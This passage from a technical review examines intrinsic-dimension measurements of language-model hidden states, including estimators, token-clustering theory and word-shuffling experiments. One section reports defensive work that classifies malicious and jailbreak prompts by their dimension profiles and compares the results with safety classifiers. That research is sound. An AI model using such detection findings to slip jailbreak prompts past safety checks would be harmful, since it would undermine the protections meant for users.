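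Both groups could therefore be right. Information may become readable at the peak and come to dominate the distances in the dip. But the two methods would lead a researcher to pick different layers as the richest in meaning. Neither group varied the point and the test separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes to the disagreement.

### Is the last token a good summary?

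Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of point directly in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. They used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as most models in this literature. They took sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels and paired each with its translation. A sentence and its translation share a meaning but few words, so a vector that captures meaning should have the same neighbours in both languages.

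Acevedo and colleagues computed the information imbalance between English and Italian for three kinds of point: the last token, the last several tokens joined into one vector, and the average of those tokens. The last token alone predicted the translation's neighbours clearly worse than the other two, and the average predicted them best. They conclude that semantic information is spread across many tokens. With all three kinds of point, the imbalance was lowest in the central layers, which means shared meaning was most detectable there.

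This is good evidence that a last-token vector is a noisy measure of meaning, but weaker evidence that the vector lacks the meaning. An English sentence and its Italian translation often end in different words, and each last-token vector also carries information about its own word and the likely next one. Those differences would push the two vectors apart even if both held the full meaning, and averaging would cancel much of this effect. Acevedo and colleagues also removed the last two tokens of every sentence, because these were punctuation marks that would have made the vectors trivially similar. The experiment therefore couldn't detect whether a closing full stop summarises the sentence better than the word before it.

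They also measured how well a last token's neighbours predict those of an earlier token. In DeepSeek-V3's first layers, the last token was already uninformative about the token five places back. The link was strongest about 60% to 90% of the way through the network, and much weaker in Llama 3 8B. The last token may therefore represent its text better in deep layers and large models than in the 7-billion-parameter models where most researchers have used it.

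### How much depends on the final word?

A last-token vector also represents a particular word, and Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the words in a sample can decide the result of a comparison. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition sample only about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, the prepositions showed the higher dimension.

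To explain the reversal, they built eleven collections of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each passage cut off at a noun. The number of different final nouns in a collection ranged from one to 10,000. In the early and middle layers, a passage's nearest neighbours nearly always ended in the same noun. What GRIDE measures therefore depends on whether its neighbourhood extends beyond the passages that share a final noun.

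Take 100 nouns with 100 passages each, so that every point has 99 others with the same final noun. At a range scaling of 64, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares can end in the same noun, and the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with its context. At 256, GRIDE compares the 128th and 256th neighbours, which must both end in other nouns, so the estimate describes how different words are arranged. At 128, one neighbour can fall inside the group and the other can't. For N texts and a range scaling of k, the changeover begins when the number of different final words reaches

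n = N/k

The switch occurred where the formula predicts in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested, and also with a different estimator. The formula also explains the results for nouns and prepositions. Osman and colleagues used a range scaling of 128, while the first comparison had about 230 texts per preposition and fewer than four per noun. The preposition estimate therefore mostly described contexts and the noun estimate described vocabulary, so the two estimates measured different things.

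Cheng and colleagues ended each text at its twentieth word or punctuation mark, whatever that was, so their clouds probably mix the two cases. A word that makes up 5% of running text would end about 500 of 10,000 excerpts, more than enough to fill a neighbourhood of 64, while a rare word might end only one or two. This mixing doesn't undermine their finding of a peak, because Osman and colleagues found a mid-layer peak on both sides of the changeover, but it does make the peak's height harder to compare between text collections. BookCorpus gave lower peaks than the other two collections. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to BookCorpus being less typical of the models' training data, but a different mix of final words could also contribute.

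Peaks in the late layers require more cautious interpretation. Near the changeover, Osman and colleagues saw a second, sharper peak in the last layers, which they traced to neighbourhoods no longer being dominated by a single word. In the most varied collections, the share of neighbours with the same final word fell from almost 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the end of the network. The unexplained second rise in Cheng and colleagues' curves might have a similar cause.

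### Counting the choices in a sentence

The number of independent features in natural text is unknown, so estimates of it can't be checked. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, therefore generated sentences in which they could control that number. Each sentence had 17 words, 12 of them in slots such as nationality, job or colour, with 50 possible words per slot. When they filled every slot independently, each sentence had 12 free choices. Tying neighbouring slots together in twos, threes or fours reduced this to 6, 4 or 3 choices without changing how often each word appeared.

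Sentences with more free choices had a higher estimated dimension at every layer of every fully trained model tested. The gap between the 12-choice and 3-choice sentences settled at about 25 dimensions, so the 12-choice sentences must have had more than 25, which is more than twice the number of choices. This is presumably because a choice among 50 words can move the vector in several directions. We can therefore use the dimension to rank collections by how freely their parts combine, but not to count the parts.

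Lee and colleagues also measured linear dimension, the number of straight-line directions needed to capture 99% of the cloud's variance. The rolled sheet of paper from the first section has a linear dimension of three, one more than its intrinsic dimension. In the language models, the intrinsic dimension, or the number of independent ways the sentences vary, stayed roughly in the tens whatever the model's size, while the linear dimension was in the thousands and grew in proportion to the length of the hidden state.

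Lee and colleagues argue that linear dimension reflects the form of language and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. They compressed each dataset with gzip, a common file-compression program, and used the compressed size as a rough measure of surface complexity. In Llama 3, Mistral and the Pythia models from 410 million parameters up, the rank correlation with compressed size was between 0.86 and 1 for linear dimension and between −0.36 and 0.05 for intrinsic dimension. Scrambling the words raised the linear dimension and lowered the intrinsic one.

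The near-zero correlation between file size and intrinsic dimension is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it comes from only eight kinds of dataset, four ordered and four scrambled. Among the ordered datasets, those with more free choices had larger files and a higher intrinsic dimension. Scrambling made files larger but lowered the dimension, so the two effects roughly cancelled in the overall correlation. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on surface variety and also on something that scrambling destroys.

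Changes during training also support the idea that this is learned. In Pythia, the dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000, and then its pattern across the layers changed. Scores on standard language tests began to improve at about the same step. From then on, the number of free choices had little effect on the dimension of scrambled sentences but still had a large effect on that of ordered ones.

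Baroni and colleagues applied the same approach to grammar, using pairs of nearly identical sentences. One pair differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses, as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". The nested "that" version had the higher dimension, and in five of the six models the difference typically appeared around or just before the peak. They then removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. In all the models except Gemma and Qwen, removing layers within the peak was especially disruptive for the nested sentences. These are among the few causal results in this literature.

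Baroni and colleagues also compared sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") with versions that put the clause at the end. The first kind is harder for people to process, and its cloud had the higher dimension before the peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared, and in four models it reversed. They suggest that this is because the last token is inside the nested clause only in the second kind. If so, the cloud's dimension partly reflected what the model was in the middle of reading rather than the difficulty of the sentence as a whole.

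### Watching an answer form

The last token should be especially informative when the next token is the answer to a question. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 openly available models. At each layer, they compared the intrinsic dimension at the last token with the accuracy of the answer the model would give if that layer were its last. They measured this accuracy by converting the hidden state directly into word probabilities and checking whether the top prediction was the correct letter.

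Dimensions ranged from about 5 to 37, in models whose vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The dimension rose and fell most clearly in the output of each layer's feed-forward network, which the model adds to the hidden state. It changed more smoothly in the hidden states themselves. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the peak was sharp and accuracy jumped as the dimension fell. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as the model narrowing the possible answers just before it selects one.

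Their account of the science questions is less consistent. They describe a flat curve with steadily rising accuracy and no marked compression, but also say that the sharpest gain in accuracy always follows the peak. They call the link correlational, and the dimension poorly predicted which model would do well. In the Llama family, models with a lower final-layer dimension tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot between datasets, and the relationship vanished when they counted only models that beat the baseline.

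In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2025) used the last-token cloud to compare in-context learning, which puts solved examples of a task in the prompt and leaves the network unchanged, with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They tested four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight datasets, with 5,000 prompts per cloud, and averaged the TwoNN dimension over all layers.

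Prompts with five examples gave an average dimension about 13 higher than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning was more accurate on every dataset. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning scored 68%, compared with 43% for prompts with ten examples. On the MMLU knowledge test, the gap was about one point. A higher dimension therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned a task better.

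Janapati and Ji take the difference as evidence that the two methods organise the model's representations differently. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned models received only the question, while each in-context prompt also contained its own random selection of examples, which gave the last tokens more ways to differ. In support of this explanation, the untouched model's dimension was within 0.6 of the fine-tuned model's when it also received only the question. Prompt length can't be the only factor, however, because the dimension stopped rising, and sometimes fell, after about five to ten examples. Janapati and Ji suggest that by then the model has identified the task, so different prompts produce more similar vectors.

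Doimo and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite ranking, with fine-tuned models often higher, and the disagreement remains unexplained. Joshi and colleagues found that extra examples lowered the dimension in the final layer, most clearly for the feed-forward output, while Janapati and Ji averaged over every layer and found the opposite effect. These two results could both hold if the prompts' representations spread out in the middle layers and draw together at the end.

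### Which features can appear in the cloud?

Only features that differ between prompts can add to the cloud's dimension. Topic can contribute in a cloud built from mixed web pages, but much less in one built from articles on a single subject. If every prompt asks for a letter from A to D, any feature that makes the model answer with a letter is the same at every point and adds nothing to the dimension. Detecting task features would require a cloud that includes prompts for several tasks. The model's answer does vary between questions, and the vector has to contain it in the last layers.

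Even then, we can't identify the features from the dimension alone. Cheng and colleagues needed probes to connect the peak they found with grammar and meaning, because a different set of features could have produced a peak of the same height.

The cloud also omits anything the model computes at an earlier token and doesn't carry forward to the last one. In "The cat sat on the mat", the hidden state of "cat" may contain details about cats that don't help predict what follows "mat".

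## What does the within-sequence cloud reveal?

The within-sequence cloud includes the hidden states that a last-token cloud leaves out, such as the one for "cat" in "The cat sat on the mat". It also shows the input to a layer. Attention updates each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens in the same prompt, so the arrangement of the vectors at one layer helps determine their arrangement at the next.

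### Tokens as moving particles

Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys a simplified model of this process. Tokens are particles on the surface of a sphere, and depth in the network plays the role of time. If x_i is the vector of token i, with length 1, its velocity is

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j w_ij x_j), with w_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k)

The sum is a weighted average of all the prompt's vectors. As in real attention, vectors more similar to x_i get more weight, and β sets how much more. P_i removes the part of the average that lies along x_i, so the token turns towards the average but stays on the sphere. Staying on the sphere imitates the normalisation step in real networks, which rescales vectors to a standard length.

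When two tokens' vectors are 60 degrees apart and β = 1, each token gives the other a weight of 0.38 and turns towards it at 0.33 radians per unit of time. At β = 9, the weight drops to 0.011 and the tokens turn about 34 times more slowly. Tokens in this model always attract one another, but when β is large, only close neighbours attract each other strongly.

A token's velocity does not depend on which token each of the other vectors belongs to. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) points out that the empirical measure, which puts a weight of 1/n on each of the prompt's n vectors, therefore fully describes the motion. This holds provided that the vectors already include any information about word order.

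### What the clustering theorems prove

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved that the tokens in this model converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, in any space of three or more dimensions. They extended earlier results about synchronisation on spheres.

The proof relies on an energy that increases as the tokens come together. The motion always raises this energy, so the tokens must approach an arrangement where it stops rising. Every such arrangement is unstable except the one with all tokens at a single point, because some small shift of the tokens lets the energy rise again. A random start has zero probability of leading to an unstable arrangement.

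The model differs from a real language model in many ways. It has one attention head and no feed-forward network, its weights in every layer are identity matrices, which leave vectors unchanged, and every token attends to every other. The theorem also describes behavior at infinite depth, whereas the models in this literature typically have 32 layers.

Convergence can take a very long time. In simulations, tokens usually gather into several clusters that then barely move, because distant clusters hardly attract one another. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) simulated 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64. The tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters hardly moved between then and time 500. The time to reach the final state grows exponentially with the square root of β, so Karagodin and colleagues expect the temporary clusters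 to matter more in practice than the final state.

Trained networks show some clustering too. Rigollet gives the example of ALBERT, an encoder whose token vectors have dot products that move towards 1 with depth. But ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer and has no causal mask, which makes it an unusually close match to the theory. Clustering also depends on what the theory assumes about the weights. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) proves that when some of the weights are random, two tokens can settle at opposite points of the sphere instead of meeting.

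Strong clustering doesn't necessarily lower the intrinsic dimension. TwoNN and GRIDE use ratios of distances, so halving every distance leaves their estimates unchanged, and a 10-dimensional cloud could shrink almost to a point and still have an estimated dimension of 10. If the tokens form several tight clusters, each with more tokens than the estimator's neighbourhood, the estimate reflects the dimension within clusters, not the number of clusters. The theorems therefore give a reason to study the cloud, but they don't predict its dimension.

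### What causal masking changes

Under causal masking, the sum for token k includes only tokens 1 to k, so the other tokens do not influence the first. The tokens no longer increase one shared energy, so the earlier proof fails. Karagodin and colleagues instead worked through the tokens in order. The value matrix transforms each vector before attention averages them, and they proved that if it is the identity, every token converges to the first token's starting position, whichever matrices set the attention weights.

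For other value matrices, they conjectured that the tokens gather at two opposite points when the matrix stretches one direction more than all others. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen and Do, 2026) proves part of this conjecture and extends it to weights that change over time. It also shows that the tokens' paths collapse onto a two-dimensional structure. This is closer to a prediction about dimension, but clouds from trained models have a dimension of around 10, so these models don't reach this two-dimensional state in most layers.

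Masking also weakens the argument for measuring the whole cloud. In a prompt of 1,024 tokens, attention updates token 10 using ten vectors, token 512 using half the cloud, and only the last token using all of it. Masking also makes token order matter, so two prompts with identical clouds could develop differently in the next layer. The dimension of the full cloud therefore summarizes the layer's input but omits much of the information that determines the next layer.

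### How the dimension changes across layers

Viswanathan and colleagues measured the dimension of their 2,244 clouds at every layer. In Llama 3 8B, the average dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, around layer 10 of 32, and then declined. Mistral and Pythia gave similar curves, and two other estimators gave the same overall shape as GRIDE. For OPT, they plotted one prompt, whose dimension peaked around layer 20.

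Like the within-sequence cloud, the last-token cloud peaks later in OPT than in the other models, and the two clouds peak at similar layers. This suggests that the two peaks have a common cause. Differences in topic between texts can't be the whole cause, because they cancel out in a within-sequence cloud. The residual is the more likely source, because it is the only part of the decomposition into position, context and residual that varies much in both clouds.

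Pythia had a lower average peak than Llama 3 and Mistral at range scaling 2, although the difference was small compared with the variation between prompts. In the first version of their paper, Viswanathan and colleagues suggested that this might be because Pythia was trained on the Pile, the source of the test texts. However, the three models' peaks were closer together at range scalings of 4 and 8. Familiarity with the texts should not depend on the neighbourhood size, so the choice of scale may explain part of the gap.

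They also measured the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a prompt. It increased with depth, as the clustering theory suggests, but stayed closer to zero in ordinary text than in shuffled text. The tokens of a real document thus keep fairly distinct directions in Llama 3 and do not come close to collapsing to one point.

The peak develops during training. Early in Pythia's training, the dimension was low and nearly the same in every layer. It then rose, and fell slightly after the 64K checkpoint, a little under halfway through training. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that being able to represent more raises a model's dimension, while predicting better lowers it. The evidence for the late fall is thin because it comes from a single prompt, and the comparison based on 50 prompts covers only the untrained and fully trained models. In the last-token cloud, by contrast, Cheng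 and colleagues found that the dimension grew in every layer.

### Song and colleagues' correlator

Song and colleagues describe a similar expansion and contraction, but they didn't use distances between neighbours. They infer the dimension from a quantity they call the correlator, the average dot product between two different tokens' vectors divided by the average squared length of a vector:

E = ⟨t_i·t_j⟩ / ⟨|t|²⟩

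The correlator is close to 0 when the vectors point in unrelated directions and 1 when they are identical. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose briefly, dropped almost to 0 within roughly the first tenth of the layers, and then climbed towards 1. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in other Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and in versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

To convert the correlator into a dimension d, they treat a layer as a projection that removes some of the directions in which tokens vary. Suppose that the cloud has 101 dimensions and the layer removes 50 at random. Each vector then loses about half its squared length. If the dot products between different tokens stay the same, the correlator doubles while d − 1 falls from 100 to 50. This gives the general rule

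E × (d − 1) = constant

Song and colleagues find the constant by giving the model random weights and running the same text through it. They assume that the tokens in this untrained network spread over every available dimension, so d is the length of the hidden state. For example, if that length is 2,001 and the correlator levels off at 0.005, the constant is 10. A trained model of the same size would then have a dimension of 101 at a layer where the correlator falls to 0.1, and about 12 at a later layer where it reaches 0.9. These numbers are invented, but the resulting dimensions match the orders of magnitude in the paper, which reports about 100 for what it calls the model's working space and about 10 at the output.

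The link between the correlator and dimension is weak. For a long text, the average dot product between tokens is almost exactly the squared length of the cloud's mean vector. The correlator therefore measures how far the cloud's centre is from the origin, relative to the typical length of a vector. A 40-dimensional cloud centred on the origin has a correlator of about 0. Shifting every point by the same vector, one three times as long as a typical vector in the cloud, raises the correlator to 0.9 without changing the distances between points or the dimension.

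The same problem affects the calibration. Random vectors centred on the origin have an average dot product of zero in any number of dimensions. If a random network's correlator levels off above zero, it does so because the vectors share a direction, which is little evidence of how many dimensions they fill. Song and colleagues also derive their rule for layers that reduce the dimension, but they apply it to the early layers, where they believe the dimension grows.

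A single very long vector can also distort the correlator. Imagine 499 tokens with identical vectors of length 1 and one token with a perpendicular vector of length 100. The average cosine similarity is 0.996, but the correlator is only 0.05. An attention sink could have this effect if its vector is much longer than the rest. Song and colleagues report that cosine similarity follows the same general trend as the correlator, so vector length alone doesn't explain the early drop. They also say that the two measures diverge in the working space, where Song and colleagues estimate the dimension to be about 100.

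The data are also limited to five passages adapted from Wikipedia, each 270 to 629 words long. Among models with the same size and architecture, those with a smaller working space tended to perform better, but Song and colleagues compared only a few models. They also present the output dimension as similar to that of human language. Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) got the figure of about 10 for human language by measuring a neural network's vectors for human-written text, so the comparison is between two networks and doesn't show that either resembles the human mind.

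The correlator is good evidence that tokens' vectors become more aligned in the later layers, but weak evidence about how many dimensions they occupy. The expansion it shows also comes much earlier than the peak measured with GRIDE, so the two methods' results match only in their broad pattern.

### Features that change within a text

A feature can add to the within-sequence dimension only if it changes from token to token. Token position qualifies because it changes at every step, but the topic of a document about tax law does not, since it stays roughly constant. Studies of particular features have found others besides position that change within a sequence.

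One is the number of characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

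Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the hidden states after layer 2 across all tokens with that count. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. The bends let the model keep nearby counts distinct without using a separate direction for each.

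They also tested whether the model uses this curve. One of their prompts stopped 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum", which was too long to fit. By replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, they could change whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six directions. Deleting those directions greatly harmed the model's predictions where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere.

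The model uses this geometry directly in later steps. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width when the count and the width differ by a particular amount. Several heads respond to different amounts, and together they give the number of characters left on the line. The model represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

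In a single wrapped document, the tokens would move along this curve once per line, but the character count would still add at most one dimension to the within-sequence cloud. We could not tell from a dimension estimate of 10 instead of 9 that the model was counting characters. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve only because they averaged over many texts and knew which quantity to look for.

Other features change more slowly. Lubana and colleagues trained a tool to split each hidden state of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, into a part it could predict from the preceding tokens and a part that was new. The predictable part was large but changed relatively little. It made up 74% to 81% of the reconstructed vector's length on stories, web pages and code, but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 64% to 66%.

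The within-sequence cloud follows the events of a story. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, and found that the predictable parts of two tokens' representations were more alike when both tokens came from the same event. The new part responded mainly to individual words and sudden changes. Distances between tokens depend only on what varies between them, so the within-sequence dimension probably reflects the new part more than the predictable one. Lubana and colleagues' measurements of dimension can't confirm this because they compare many texts at a fixed position.

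A text can also change what a word's vector represents. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by walking from neighbour to neighbour on the grid, without describing the grid. They averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens to locate the word in the model's vector space.

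As the list grew, the averages in the later layers came to form a grid. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of words that are neighbours on the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model rapidly improved at predicting a valid next word. Copying earlier pairs of neighbours from the list could not explain the improvement.

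In a similar experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the ring. But when Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order, the usual weekly cycle still occupied the two directions with the most variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

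A last-token cloud of unrelated 20-token excerpts would not show this kind of change, because it happens over one long text. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task and found that models often could not apply the new arrangement flexibly, even when it was visible in their representations.

### Classifying individual texts

The within-sequence method gives each text an intrinsic dimension at every layer, so a classifier can use these values to sort texts. Tulchinskii and colleagues had proposed using intrinsic dimension to detect machine-written text. Viswanathan and colleagues then applied the idea to malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its safety training.

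They used three public collections of prompts, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign examples of 500 to 1,000 tokens. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, measured the dimension at every layer, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting list of numbers, called the ID profile. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the entropy of next-word predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are. They obtained the predictions from each layer's hidden states using a method called the Tuned Lens. They also tested two existing safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

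| Collection | ID profile | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The numbers are accuracies, and random guessing would give 0.5. The ID profile beat both safety classifiers on every collection, but the comparison favours it. Viswanathan and colleagues trained it on 80% of each collection and tested it on the rest, while the safety classifiers were not trained on these prompts. Llama Guard also sorts prompts into categories of harmful content, which is a somewhat different task. Entropy is a fairer comparison, and it did better than the ID profile on two of the three collections.

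Shorter prompts gave less consistent results.

| Prompt length in tokens | Malicious, ID | Attack, ID | Jailbreak, ID | Jailbreak, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 200–300 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 300–400 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 400–500 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 500–1,000 (main test) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an estimate from 100 points has about three times the standard error of one from 1,000. This fits the steady decline on the Malicious collection but not the results on Jailbreak, where the ID profile's accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.92 once prompts exceed 500 tokens, while entropy's accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.65. Noise in the estimator can't explain why entropy gets worse on longer prompts. The long and short prompts in this collection may be different kinds of text, in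 which case the 0.92 might not hold for other jailbreaks.

The Attack collection has a clearer problem. It originally contained only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues added benign examples from the Pile. A classifier could score well by distinguishing instructions to a chatbot from web pages, scientific papers and computer code, without detecting anything malicious. Prompt length could also help the classifier, because the dimension estimate depends partly on the number of tokens, and prompts in the main test ranged from 500 to 1,000 tokens.

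Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on the others, using only the first 15 layers. They report that it transferred well, particularly when trained on Malicious or Attack. This makes it less likely that the classifier relies entirely on quirks of a single collection. A stronger test would match benign and malicious prompts for length and format, and include an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples.

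## Why does shuffling move the two dimensions in opposite directions?

Shuffling the words of a text lowers the dimension of the last-token cloud and raises that of the within-sequence cloud. The two results come from different papers, which used different sample sizes, text lengths and ways of shuffling, so some of the contrast could come from these differences rather than from the clouds.

### Two ways to shuffle

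Cheng and colleagues put all the words and punctuation marks of a text collection into random order, then cut the result into sequences of 20. Common words stayed common, but neighbouring words could come from different novels, so the grammar, meaning and topic disappeared. The last-token dimension stayed low in all layers, without the high peak found on ordinary text.

Viswanathan and colleagues kept the tokens of each document together. They cut a text of 1,024 tokens into equal blocks and put the blocks into random order, without changing the order inside each block. The number of blocks is 4 to the power S, where S is the shuffle index. This is how the method works on a text of 16 words, if every word is one token:

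| S | Blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 block of 16 | The cat sat on the mat while rain fell on the old roof of the house |
| 1 | 4 blocks of 4 | fell on the old / The cat sat on / roof of the house / the mat while rain |
| 2 | 16 blocks of 1 | roof the on mat The of rain old while the sat house fell cat on the |

A 1,024-token text has six levels of shuffling. The blocks shrink from the whole text at S = 0 to 256, 64, 16, 4 and then 1 token at S = 5. Viswanathan and colleagues used BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share, to measure how much shuffling changed the text. The average score was 0.99 for blocks of 256 tokens, 0.86 for blocks of 16, 0.42 for blocks of 4 and 0.03 after a full shuffle.

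The peak in the within-sequence dimension rose with the shuffle index. This trend comes from measurements on a single scientific paper in Llama 3 8B, so the small increases at low shuffle indices are weak evidence. Reordering four blocks of 256 tokens barely changes the local context of most words, so a small change at that level could be noise in the estimate.

The evidence for a difference between ordinary and fully shuffled text is much stronger. In Llama 3, the average peak across all 2,244 documents was higher for shuffled text, and two other dimension estimators gave the same result. In the first version of the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues also plotted six random documents separately, and the shuffled peak was higher in all six, by varying amounts.

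### Replacing words instead of moving them

In another experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the word order but replaced some words with random, unrelated ones. They used Wikipedia text and Llama 3 8B, and raised the share of replaced words from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The within-sequence dimension, averaged over all layers, was already clearly higher at 10% and kept rising with the share. In individual layers, most of the increase had occurred by 40% to 60%. The gaps were largest in layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29.

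A calculation suggests why the rise levels off there. If 10% of the words are random, a run of five words has a 59% chance of containing no random word (0.9 to the fifth power). At 40% the chance is 8%, and at 60% it is 1%. If a token's vector depends mostly on the few words before it, nearly every context already contains a random word at the halfway point, so replacing more words adds little to the rise.

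Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the dimension tracks how coherent the text is, rather than only separating normal text from abnormal text. But replacing words also makes the vocabulary more varied. An article about a football club repeats "club" and "season" many times, while a random substitute may appear only once. This variety could raise the dimension even if the model's representations didn't depend on context.

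Shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps the same words. A better replacement test would substitute words consistently, for example by turning every "club" into "lantern", to preserve the pattern of repetition. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method leaves the syntactic skeleton intact, but this is hard to accept at the higher levels of replacement, since at 100% none of the original words remain to carry the grammar.

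### The 20-token test

To make the two experiments more comparable, Viswanathan and colleagues built a last-token cloud, as described earlier, from 20-token excerpts of their own documents. They built a second cloud after shuffling the tokens within each excerpt. They compared these clouds with the within-sequence clouds of one document, before and after shuffling.

Ordinary text still had the more prominent peak in the last-token cloud, while shuffled text had it in the within-sequence cloud. Therefore, neither mixing words from different documents nor using a sample of 10,000 texts is necessary for the last-token dimension to fall.

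Lee and colleagues provide independent support, since they saw the dimension fall when they scrambled their artificial sentences. They moved words only within each sentence and used TwoNN, so the fall doesn't depend on the large neighbourhoods that Cheng and colleagues chose. The gap in dimension between ordered and shuffled sentences was close to zero at five words and grew as the sentences lengthened to 17 words.

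A change in the final words probably doesn't explain this fall. The ordered 17-word sentences always end in one of 50 job names, so each final word has about 200 sentences. After shuffling, any word can come last, and a typical slot word ends only about 12 of the 10,000 sentences. But TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, and 12 sentences are enough for both neighbours to share the point's final word. The estimate can therefore stay on the same side of the changeover that Osman and colleagues found. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the mix of final words should hardly change, because shuffling text and cutting ordinary text at arbitrary places both pick final words in proportion to their frequency.

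Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the 20-token test with t-SNE plots of layer 11. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a flat map in two steps:

1. It converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours. It adjusts the distance scale separately for each point, so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours.
2. It moves the points around on the map until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

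In the t-SNE plots, the ordinary and shuffled vectors occupy separate regions in both kinds of cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that they lie on separate manifolds. The plots support the weaker claim that a shuffled vector's nearest neighbours are mostly other shuffled vectors. t-SNE can break a connected cloud into islands, and their sizes and the distances between them often mean little. Counting how many of each vector's neighbours came from the same version of the text would have tested the separation directly.

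The plots also can't show which cloud has the higher dimension. Every t-SNE map has two dimensions, whatever the dimension of the original cloud, and the adjustment in the first step hides differences in how tightly the points are packed.

### Shared meaning can't explain both results

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the low dimension of a coherent text to its shared meaning. Its tokens are about related things, so their vectors vary in few ways, and shuffling weakens this connection. They apply the same reasoning to last-token clouds, whose dimension is high, around 40, because the final tokens of unrelated texts share little meaning.

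They then reverse the rule for shuffled last tokens, saying that these have a lower dimension because they are "less likely to share semantic content". But if weak shared meaning raises the dimension from 10 to 40, weakening it further should raise the dimension again.

The conflict may arise because two texts can share little meaning for different reasons. A text about cats and a text about tax law have different meanings, which gives their final vectors more ways to differ. Two shuffled texts may have hardly any meaning to share, so their final vectors have fewer ways to differ. An explanation therefore needs to account for both how much meaning the model extracts from each text and how much that meaning varies from point to point.

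The shared-meaning explanation is also hard to reconcile with the average cosine similarity between token vectors, which is higher in shuffled documents than in ordinary ones. If similar directions were a sign of shared meaning, shuffling would have increased shared meaning, and the dimension should have fallen.

Cosine similarity is probably a poor guide here because, like Song and colleagues' correlator, it changes when all the vectors shift together. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found that the last tokens of different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. Yet Pythia has one of the two highest last-token peaks in Cheng and colleagues' results.

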